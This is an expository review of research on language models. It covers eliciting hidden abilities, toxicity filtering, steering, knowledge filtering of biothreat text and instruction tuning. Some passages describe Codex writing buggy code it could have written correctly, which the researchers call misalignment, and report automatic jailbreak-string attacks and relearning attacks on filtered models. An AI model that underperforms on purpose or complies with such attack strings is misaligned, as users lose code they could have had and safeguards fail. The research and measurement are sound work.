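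Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judging grammar. The direct method nearly always gave the best result. The further a prompt departed from plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompted question about language isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the underlying knowledge. Katzir had based his case partly on asking ChatGPT such questions.

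The experiment used only three kinds of prompt, and none contained worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for its chat models. OpenAI also restricted access to another model's probabilities two days before a conference accepted their paper.

The direct method works for grammar because most published sentences are grammatical, so the likelier sentence is usually the better one. It works much less well for facts. After the pupil's nine wrong answers, "Sydney" is the likelier continuation, so reading the probability would only measure more precisely how the model imitates the pupil. A myth that most web pages repeat is likewise the likelier continuation. Even for grammar, a correct sentence about a rare subject can be less likely than an ungrammatical one about a common subject. Hu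 and Levy avoided this problem by using pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

An evaluator could also copy the answer "Sydney" into a fresh prompt and ask the model whether it is correct. If the model rejects it and offers "Canberra", it already had the knowledge when it answered "Sydney". GPT-3 did something like this without being asked when it wrote the line correcting Stephen Hawking.

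A test of whether a model can spot wrong answers has to include correct answers too. A model that calls every answer wrong would catch all the mistakes without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of answer gives (0 + 100)/2 = 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Hu and Levy scored their yes-or-no grammar questions this way.

Success on this test can also overstate what the model can do, since recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one. Many people who can't write a tune can tell when one is out of key. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because a model that can produce good answers may still be unable to judge them. Mielke and colleagues (2022), cited by Hu and Levy, found that chatbots' expressed confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. The failed self-criticism in Xing and colleagues' experiment therefore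 doesn't prove that junk posts had destroyed the model's ability to reason.

Researchers can use a model's probabilities to judge its answers without asking it a question. The Codex researchers had the model write many programs for each problem. Choosing the program to which Codex gave the highest average probability per token worked better than choosing at random. The probabilities therefore carried some information about which programs were correct, although this method was far from a reliable check.

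### Training briefly on good examples

nost argues that prompting is an unfair test of a base model, because training did not reward the model for displaying its abilities. In nost's comparison, a mouse has a reason to show that it can find its way through a maze if there is food at the end. A fairer test would be to train the model briefly on examples of the task, so that succeeding at it lowers the model's loss.

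Training can teach a skill instead of revealing one the model already had. Sometimes an evaluator can tell which happened by comparing the number of examples with what the model can do afterward. If a model trained on ten questions about European capitals then names 150 capitals elsewhere, the examples can't have taught it those names, only what kind of answer to give. But ten worked examples of a simple rule, such as reversing the order of the words in a sentence, could teach the whole rule. As a control, the evaluator can use the same examples to train a similar model whose pretraining left out the relevant text. If that model learns just as fast, the examples probably taught the skill.

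One way to limit how much training teaches a model is to change only a small part of it. nost points out that training only the bias terms, which are constants the model adds in its calculations, can bring most of the benefit of full training, and takes this as a sign that training mainly makes existing patterns more prominent. That seems plausible, but a small adjustment can still carry new information, so the argument supports the claim without proving it.

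nost also uses GPT-3 to show how much a prompt could hide. With between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most of the tasks in question as BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller that had received training on each task. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its answers suggested, or the extra size had added very little. BERT usually saw more examples, so the comparison wasn't even. A later note in the draft mentions a method that tunes the prompt by training and makes GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. This supports the idea that ordinary prompts hid some ability, but nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

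A model's failure to improve after brief training is also evidence that it cannot do better, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the training may have been too short or the examples unsuitable. An evaluator who has varied both the length of training and the examples, and found no improvement, has much better reason to conclude that the model is unable than one who has tried a single prompt.

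### Codex and the buggy examples

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested the imitation argument with an experiment. They wanted to distinguish a model that can't do what the user wants from one that can but doesn't. They called the second kind misaligned, meaning that it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can give A and can tell situations in which users want A from those in which they want B.

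Under one definition, a model can do a task if someone can get it to succeed with a better prompt, with far less additional training than pretraining took, or by altering its internals in a way that doesn't add the skill. Success on another task that requires the skill also counts. The definition therefore covers the modular-addition case, where the model had the skill but no prompt would have revealed it.

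The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with automatic tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. The program would run but could return a wrong result, for example by stopping one item too early. They then gave Codex a new problem after three worked examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

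Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did clearly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Codex's success after correct examples shows that it could write the better code. The other half of the definition, that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code, has weaker support. The researchers inferred it by assuming that they could easily train Codex to detect the instruction asking for such code, but they didn't test this. They also admitted that their definition had problems, and it is unclear what it means for Codex to "intend" anything.

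The researchers also considered another explanation, that the buggy examples might have been so unfamiliar that they confused Codex, in which case it could not have written good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely, because the public code in its training data contains many bugs and they had chosen common kinds. A stronger check would compare the types of error. If Codex was imitating careless programmers, examples with loops that stop too early should lead to more loops that stop too early in its answers. If the examples merely confused it, the errors should be more varied.

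The growing gap fits the imitation argument, since a larger model should be better at detecting that a careless programmer wrote the earlier code. But part of the growth may occur simply because larger models solve more problems to begin with. If buggy examples reduce every model's correct solutions by a fifth, a model that solves 10 per cent of problems drops by 2 percentage points and one that solves 40 per cent drops by 8, even though both are equally sensitive to the bugs.

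### When the unfinished program contains the bug

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested models in a harder situation, with the bug in the program that the model had to complete, where it would affect the result directly. They took correct solutions, replaced an operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus, and cut the program off somewhere after the change. This produced 1,896 test cases. The table gives the percentage of completions that passed all the tests.

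| Start of the program | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | InCoder 1B | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0 | 54.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| One potential bug | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removed, leaving only the task description | 4.7 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| One potential bug, but a model rewrites the most suspicious line first | 14.1 | 24.9 | 9.1 | 16.4 |

All four models did worse with a buggy start than with no start at all. The failures of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model suggest a cause other than imitation, even though the imitation argument also predicts this result. Dinh and colleagues read those failures and found that in 90 per cent of the test cases the model hadn't reacted to the bug. It mostly wrote the same continuation as it did after correct code. If the bug had led it to imitate a careless author, the continuation should have changed. CodeGen seems instead to have continued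 with what is usually written at that point, regardless of the bug.

The design of the test also explains part of the drop, because it made the task harder as well as the prompt worse. Dinh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original continuation fail. The models could add code but not edit the faulty line, so they had to find an unusual continuation that worked around the error, whereas a good programmer would have corrected the operator.

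The last row of the table gives more direct evidence of unused ability. A simple rule picked out the line most likely to contain a bug by finding tokens much less probable than the most probable alternative. InCoder 6B then rewrote that line for all four models, including itself. Its own success rate rose from 1.0 to 16.4 per cent, so it could repair some of the bugs it had failed to handle when it could only continue the text. For the other three models, some of the improvement is due to InCoder. When the code had no bug, rewriting lowered CodeGen 2B's success rate from 54.9 to 49.6 per cent.

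Dinh and colleagues repeated the experiment with real mistakes from programming contests and again found large drops. CodeGen 2B scored 37.8 per cent with a correct start and 4.3 per cent with a buggy one. Rewriting helped much less here, raising the score to 7.2 per cent, perhaps because real mistakes are subtler than a swapped operator. Removing the partial program raised it to 8.6 per cent.

Codex, CodeGen and InCoder all came out before developers routinely turned such models into coding assistants, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current systems. A modern assistant can usually edit the faulty line, run the tests and try again, which removes several of the obstacles in both experiments.

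### Tests on newer models

More recent work has made the change of conditions part of the measurement. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* covers multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Such a model may fail to say which company in a chart earned the most because it can't compare numbers, or because it misread the labels. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) treats reading the labels as a prerequisite of the comparison, and defines a model's capability on a task X as

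Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

the probability of success when the evaluator puts the prerequisites in state a. The evaluator measures it three times, first leaving the model to handle the prerequisites, then supplying them correctly, then supplying false ones. If success rises sharply once the labels are given, the model can compare numbers and the reading was at fault. If it stays low, the comparison itself is the problem. The third measurement shows whether false labels drag the model below its ordinary level.

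Dinh and colleagues similarly compared three conditions. CodeGen 2B solved 9.3 per cent of problems on its own, 54.9 per cent with a correct start and 3.1 per cent with a corrupted one. But a correct start also supplies part of the solution, so the rise to 54.9 per cent doesn't measure only hidden ability. The method isolates hidden ability better when the prerequisite is separate from the task, as reading a label is separate from comparing two numbers.

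A lower average score can mean that a model no longer solves some tasks at all or that it has become less consistent on all of them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these cases by giving each model four attempts at every task and reporting two figures besides the average. The ceiling is the share of tasks the model solves at least once, and the floor is the share it solves every time. Suppose a model solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt. If it later solves six of them every time and the other three never, both figures fall from 90 to 60 per cent. If it still solves all nine at least once but none of them on all four attempts, the ceiling stays at 90 per cent and the floor falls to zero.

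The researchers tested 13 models on a baseline version of their tasks, called the twin, and on another version, called the compound. Every model had a lower ceiling on the compound, so none of them had merely become inconsistent. A group of five models also became less reliable.

The paper describes a lower ceiling as a loss of capability, but the models' parameters were the same in both versions. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model keeps an ability when its surroundings change, just as the vase expert keeps his in poor light. The compound either requires further skills that the models lack or keeps them from using skills they have. The ceiling also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail four attempts in a row 66 per cent of the time, so some tasks that the models seem no longer able to solve may only have become harder.

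## Does removing abusive text make a model behave better?

If a model imitates the people who wrote its training text, a developer could try to make it polite by removing abusive text before pretraining. This works to some extent, but it also makes the model slightly worse at recognising abuse. Small models trained on some abusive text are also easier to correct afterwards than those trained on none.

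### Two filters on the same web pages

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in their age, sources or filtering. For the toxicity filter, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. For the quality filter, they used the classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books.

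The researchers tested each model in three ways. Without further training, it wrote 25 continuations of each opening from RealToxicityPrompts. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, it had to recognise offensive and hateful text. It also answered questions from about 30 datasets on subjects unrelated to toxicity. The last two columns of the table show the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4.

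| Filter on C4 | Documents kept | At least one toxic continuation in 25, harmless opening | The same, toxic opening | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | – | – |
| Toxicity, light | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, moderate | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
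| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, light | 91% | 46.0% | 85.4% | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | 44.7% | 86.5% | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality documents removed | 73% | 44.3% | 86.3% | −0.9 | −3.1 |

The strict toxicity filter roughly halved the share of harmless openings that led the model to write something abusive. Assuming every opening carried the same risk, the chance that a single continuation was toxic fell from about 2.1 to 0.9 per cent. But the filter discarded 39 per cent of the documents, and the model still wrote something abusive after more than half of the toxic openings.

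Most of the loss in recognition came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless posts designed to be hard to classify. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On Social Bias Frames, another test, it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples for 10,000 steps before testing did not make up for the missing text.

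It is less clear why the toxicity filter lowered scores on ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues note that the model may have scored lower because it had less text to train on. However, the strict quality filter removed even more text and the average score rose slightly, which counts against this explanation. Removing the same number of documents at random would have been a better check.

Removing the least toxic documents made the model better at recognising toxicity and answering questions, but it also led the model to produce more abusive text. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend this "inverse" filter to developers building tools to detect abuse. For other models, they suggest preserving the ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and using later methods to restrain what the model writes.

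### Why did the quality filter make the output more toxic?

The light quality filter raised scores in six of seven groups of questions, by roughly 1 to 6 per cent. Toxic output also rose, by 7 to 11 per cent across the four filter strengths tested.

Part of the explanation may be that well-written text often contains offensive language. Highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, and books, which the classifier scored highly, contained more profanity and sexual content than any other source in the Pile. A filter that favours book-like prose will therefore keep many novels that contain swearing. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2 per cent, while removing Wikipedia increased it by 4.2 per cent.

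Two other results don't fit this explanation. Documents that the classifier rated high and low differed little in profanity or toxicity overall. Removing the highest-rated documents instead of the lowest-rated ones also raised toxic output, by 9.7 per cent. Longpre and colleagues concluded only that a single scale of quality doesn't explain the pattern. They also couldn't explain why performance fell only on questions about books, or why it improved most on academic and biomedical questions although the classifier gives that kind of text low scores.

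Some of the rise in toxic output after quality filtering may be chance. One part of the toxicity score measures how often a model writes abusive text after prompts about gender, race and religion. For the unfiltered C4 model, the paper reports a rate of 3.9 per cent in the toxicity experiments and 3.4 per cent in the quality experiments. With 3.9 as the baseline for both, the strict quality filter would have raised toxic output by about 4 per cent instead of 9.6. The researchers did not repeat their runs because of the cost. The strict toxicity filter cut toxic output by 52 per cent, which is far too large a change to explain by chance variation of this size.

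These were all base models, though, and a filter that makes a base model more polite could still make the finished assistant worse.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues, who argued for judging pretraining text by the model that results after post-training, tested this by adding abusive text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5. They kept the amount of C4, the clean text, constant and trained each version twice.

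The added 4chan posts had little effect on ability. MMLU accuracy was 31.2 per cent without them, 32.8 per cent with a 20 per cent share and 31.4 per cent with a 25 per cent share. Guessing gives 25 per cent. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51 or 52 per cent. The base models did become more abusive.

The researchers' reason for thinking that abuse might still help has to do with how a model represents concepts. Its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A model usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i as

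Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept overlaps with nothing and 1 if it lies on the same line as another concept. If toxicity overlaps heavily with medical vocabulary, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from medicine.

They first studied this in a tiny model with only four dimensions, which had to represent 12 patterns. For N patterns in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than

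√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)),

which is 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the training text overlapped more with others than common ones did. As the researchers added examples, the overlap dropped towards the level of the common patterns, around 0.8.

Researchers trained a simple classifier for each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that bring together information from different parts of a text. Each classifier used only its head's activity to tell toxic from harmless texts. When a quarter of the model's training text came from 4chan, average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than when none did (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.67 to 1.18). The average difference was small, but more heads had highly accurate classifiers, and the next step uses only the heads with the most accurate ones.

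### Steering the model away from abuse

The researchers then changed the models' output with inference-time intervention, a form of steering that acts while the model writes. It works like this:

1. Run the model on texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and record the activity of every attention head.
2. Train a classifier for each head, and keep the 30 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
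3. For each of these heads, find the direction in which activity changes between toxic and harmless text.
4. Each time the model writes a token, shift the activity of the 30 heads towards the harmless side by a chosen amount.

A larger shift removes more toxicity but does more damage to the rest of the model, which the researchers measured by the loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. The toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections.

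| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
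| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more abusive than the other model without treatment, but less abusive after every treatment. Comparing the two at equal steering strengths overstates its advantage, though, because the same setting damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

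Comparing models with about the same loss is fairer. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minority groups (8.2 against 19.8), but its advantage disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With lighter steering, the 4chan model did better than the clean one, because weak steering gave it about the same RealToxicityPrompts score as medium steering gave the clean model, with less damage.

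The last row of the table is probably more relevant to developers, who often train on preferences but rarely steer attention heads. The method was direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the answers that people or other models preferred and less likely to give the ones they rejected. It barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 13.0, with almost the same loss in both cases. Instruction fine-tuning gave the 4chan model only a small advantage.

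Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew to 10 per cent, and more toxic beyond that, although they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues chose 25 per cent as an extreme case and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

The researchers also attacked the models with an automatic search for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 82 per cent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 per cent for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan model. With 200 requests, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could easily be chance.

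### Would a larger model benefit too?

Nobody has shown that adding abusive text to the training data would make a larger model behave better. The models in this experiment were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens and scored little better than guessing on MMLU. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts don't have to overlap as much. It might learn to separate toxicity from other concepts with far less abusive text. If so, adding more would help little.

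The clean comparison model learned from C4, which developers had filtered to remove toxic pages. Ordinary web text already contains abuse, so the experiment is better evidence against removing all abuse than for adding 4chan posts to unfiltered web text. 4chan posts probably also have a recognisable style, which could help a model distinguish them from other text, as labels do. Abuse scattered through ordinary forum threads might have a different effect.

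Other work provides some support. Longpre and colleagues found, with different models and a different kind of filter, that training on more toxic text helps a model recognise it. Maini and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. But these studies all used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

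A direct test would be to train two larger models that differ only in the toxicity filter, then give both the same post-training. The cost need not be prohibitive. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters under a $476,000 computing contract.

### When a dialect counts as abuse

A filter also needs a way to identify abusive text, and its mistakes don't affect everyone equally. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered its output during generation, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

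They then measured how well the models predicted harmless tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American versions. One of the steering methods, GeDi, raised this ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. The other steering method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

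The models' writing also differed by dialect. Xu and colleagues gave them the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare their continuations with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models all wrote less toxic text, but they all tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic half as often for these prompts as for the others.

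The labels in the training data are the likely cause. People who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is aimed at minority groups, so the names of those groups appear often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat both the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Stronger detoxification then moves the model further away from both.

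Some of the higher perplexity arises because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets. The study also changed a finished model rather than filtering its pretraining text. However, the same labels would cause similar errors in a pretraining filter, and one of the methods, further training on non-toxic comments, is similar to filtering. Longpre and colleagues cite another 2021 study, by Welbl and colleagues, as also warning that detoxification, including data filtering, can make models worse at handling the language of underrepresented groups.

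Such a model doesn't behave better for the people affected. Xu and colleagues point out that speakers of African-American English might have to change how they write to get useful answers. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. An evaluation that counts only abusive replies would not penalize a refusal to discuss Islam.

### Removing a subject instead of a tone

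Filtering works quite differently when it targets knowledge rather than abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data. They measured the effect with questions on background knowledge that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous information.

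Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, and a classifier then checked any document with at least two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining collection. The full two-stage filter increased the computation for training by less than 1 per cent.

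| | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Classifier used in the last stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answer options with each other, they scored at or near 25 per cent on the threat-related questions, which is what guessing would give. They did better when they saw all the options, perhaps because the options give clues. In the original version of the test, choosing the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

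The knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed subject after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about it. If filtering had only hidden the knowledge, much less training should have brought it out.

The filtered models still did well on questions about the subject that had been filtered out when given a passage that contained the answer. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so it offers little protection if the model can search the web.

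Filtering out scientific knowledge can succeed even though filtering for tone works poorly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because tone is a tendency, which a model can show without any precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small number of documents. If the rude forum reply about the skipping loop were deleted, the model could still learn sarcasm from many other pages, but it could not learn the fix if no other page explained the error.

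This is still a hypothesis, because no experiment has applied both kinds of filter to the same model and tested both with the same attacks. The researchers did test the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still get them to give harmful answers.

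A subject filter also makes mistakes. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was about something else. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so it would also remove many useful pages about public health. The general tests contain few questions that would reveal this loss.

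### Adding text to shape conduct

Developers can also keep toxic text in the pretraining data but label it, as Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed in 2023. A note such as "This is a non-toxic post" goes in front of each text, and a user later starts the prompt with the same words. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model's toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The smaller drop may have occurred because the opening of the prompt affected the output more than the label did, as with CTRL. The labels also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.60 to 2.73.

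O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce their filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject even further by adding false information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other heavily distorted with school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of pretraining.

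The false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Further training on them often raised scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better from the wording of the answer options.

They also think the errors were too unrelated to form a coherent false belief. This fits the earlier finding that false answers mislead small models less when the answers contradict each other. Anthropic researchers had previously changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so more carefully coordinated documents might work where these failed.

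## How far can later training change what a model says without changing what it can do?

Filtering pretraining text for tone only partly works, so developers mostly shape a model's manner later, through instruction and preference training. Both make some answers more likely and others less likely.

### How later training favours some answers

A standard mathematical description of preference training starts with the old model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x and adjusts it by a reward r:

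P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The number β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a beginner asks about the skipping loop, and the old model gives a polite, correct fix 2 per cent of the time. If the reward for that answer is 5β higher than for any other, training multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 75 per cent. If its probability had started at two in a million, it would rise to only about 0.03 per cent. On this description, preference training works best on answers the model already gives now and then.

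Instruction training uses the same loss as pretraining, but on examples of good responses. The mixture-of-authors calculation suggests why a few examples can have a large effect. Suppose a helpful expert has a weight of 1 per cent in the model's mixture, and the expert is twice as likely as any other author to write each example. After ten examples, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which gives the expert a weight of 91 per cent. Training doesn't actually do this calculation, but a single change that makes expert writing more likely everywhere lowers the loss on all ten examples. This works only if the examples are consistent, because if half of them were sarcastic, no single change would lower the loss on all of them.

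### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens.

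The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and wikiHow, which publishes how-to guides. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all read like those of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length that didn't use "I" or "my".

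Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Careful selection mattered more than quantity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either with or without their filters for quality and style. Filtering raised the average helpfulness rating, which ChatGPT gave on a scale from 1 to 6, by half a point. Adding more examples of the same kind brought little improvement.

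These results show that a small set of examples can teach a strong base model to answer well. They don't show that more later training adds no ability, because LIMA was trained only on the small set. Crowdworkers' preferences are also weak evidence of whether a model can solve a hard problem. Thirteen examples of refusing or partly refusing a request were not quite enough to make LIMA safe. It answered safely on 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but on only six of the ten with malicious intent.

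### How much information does a base model need?

Critics of the hypothesis pointed out that on many tasks a model keeps improving long after the first few thousand examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that the earlier studies had shown only that simple methods partly work. It counted knowledge as superficial if a base model could show it after changes to its output layer alone, and found that reasoning tasks needed more than that.

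Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a different measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ,

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked.

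The base models in the study solved at most 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with a minimal prompt. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability was already in the model.

Gaining the last few points took a much larger program. As a base model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had therefore made the ability much easier to reach. It also raised the best score any program achieved, from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on following instructions.

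That higher ceiling counts against the claim that later training teaches only style, but the developers had included practice material for both tests in the post-training data, which may explain part of the gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that a base model needs little extra information to do well on many difficult tasks. They don't specify how little information or how high a score would count as "superficial", so the dispute becomes one of degree. The answer probably also depends on the kind of training. A thousand example answers mostly show a base model how to respond, while long practice on problems with checked answers can make it more reliable at each step.

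### Labels instead of filters

Developers can also begin to separate what a model says from what it can do during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score. They then began the prompt with the "good" marker, as Li and colleagues did with their document labels.

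In the forum reply about the skipping loop, the sentence containing "genius" would get the "bad" marker, and "loop over a copy" would get the "good" one. The model could learn the fix from both sentences while learning that insults follow only the "bad" marker. Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents, which may be one reason Li and colleagues' labels had so little effect on some prompts.

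Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding revealing personal details, and following a style guide for Python code. Labelling the training text reduced the average toxicity score of the model's unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained with labels also did slightly better than ordinary ones on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

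Filtering came closest to matching labels. It ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text on every goal, and beat labels on Python style. But on personal details and Python style, it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger model, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. Labels made the output somewhat less varied, and on programming problems the labelled model did no better than the filtered one.

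Labelling also worked better when it started earlier in pretraining. For personal details, the unwanted-text score was 0.0013 when the labels covered all of pretraining, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The researchers also used another model to search for prompts that would draw out personal details. After ten rounds of this search, the fully labelled model did about as badly as the late-labelled one did after the first round. Neither model was safe, since the scores kept rising with every round.

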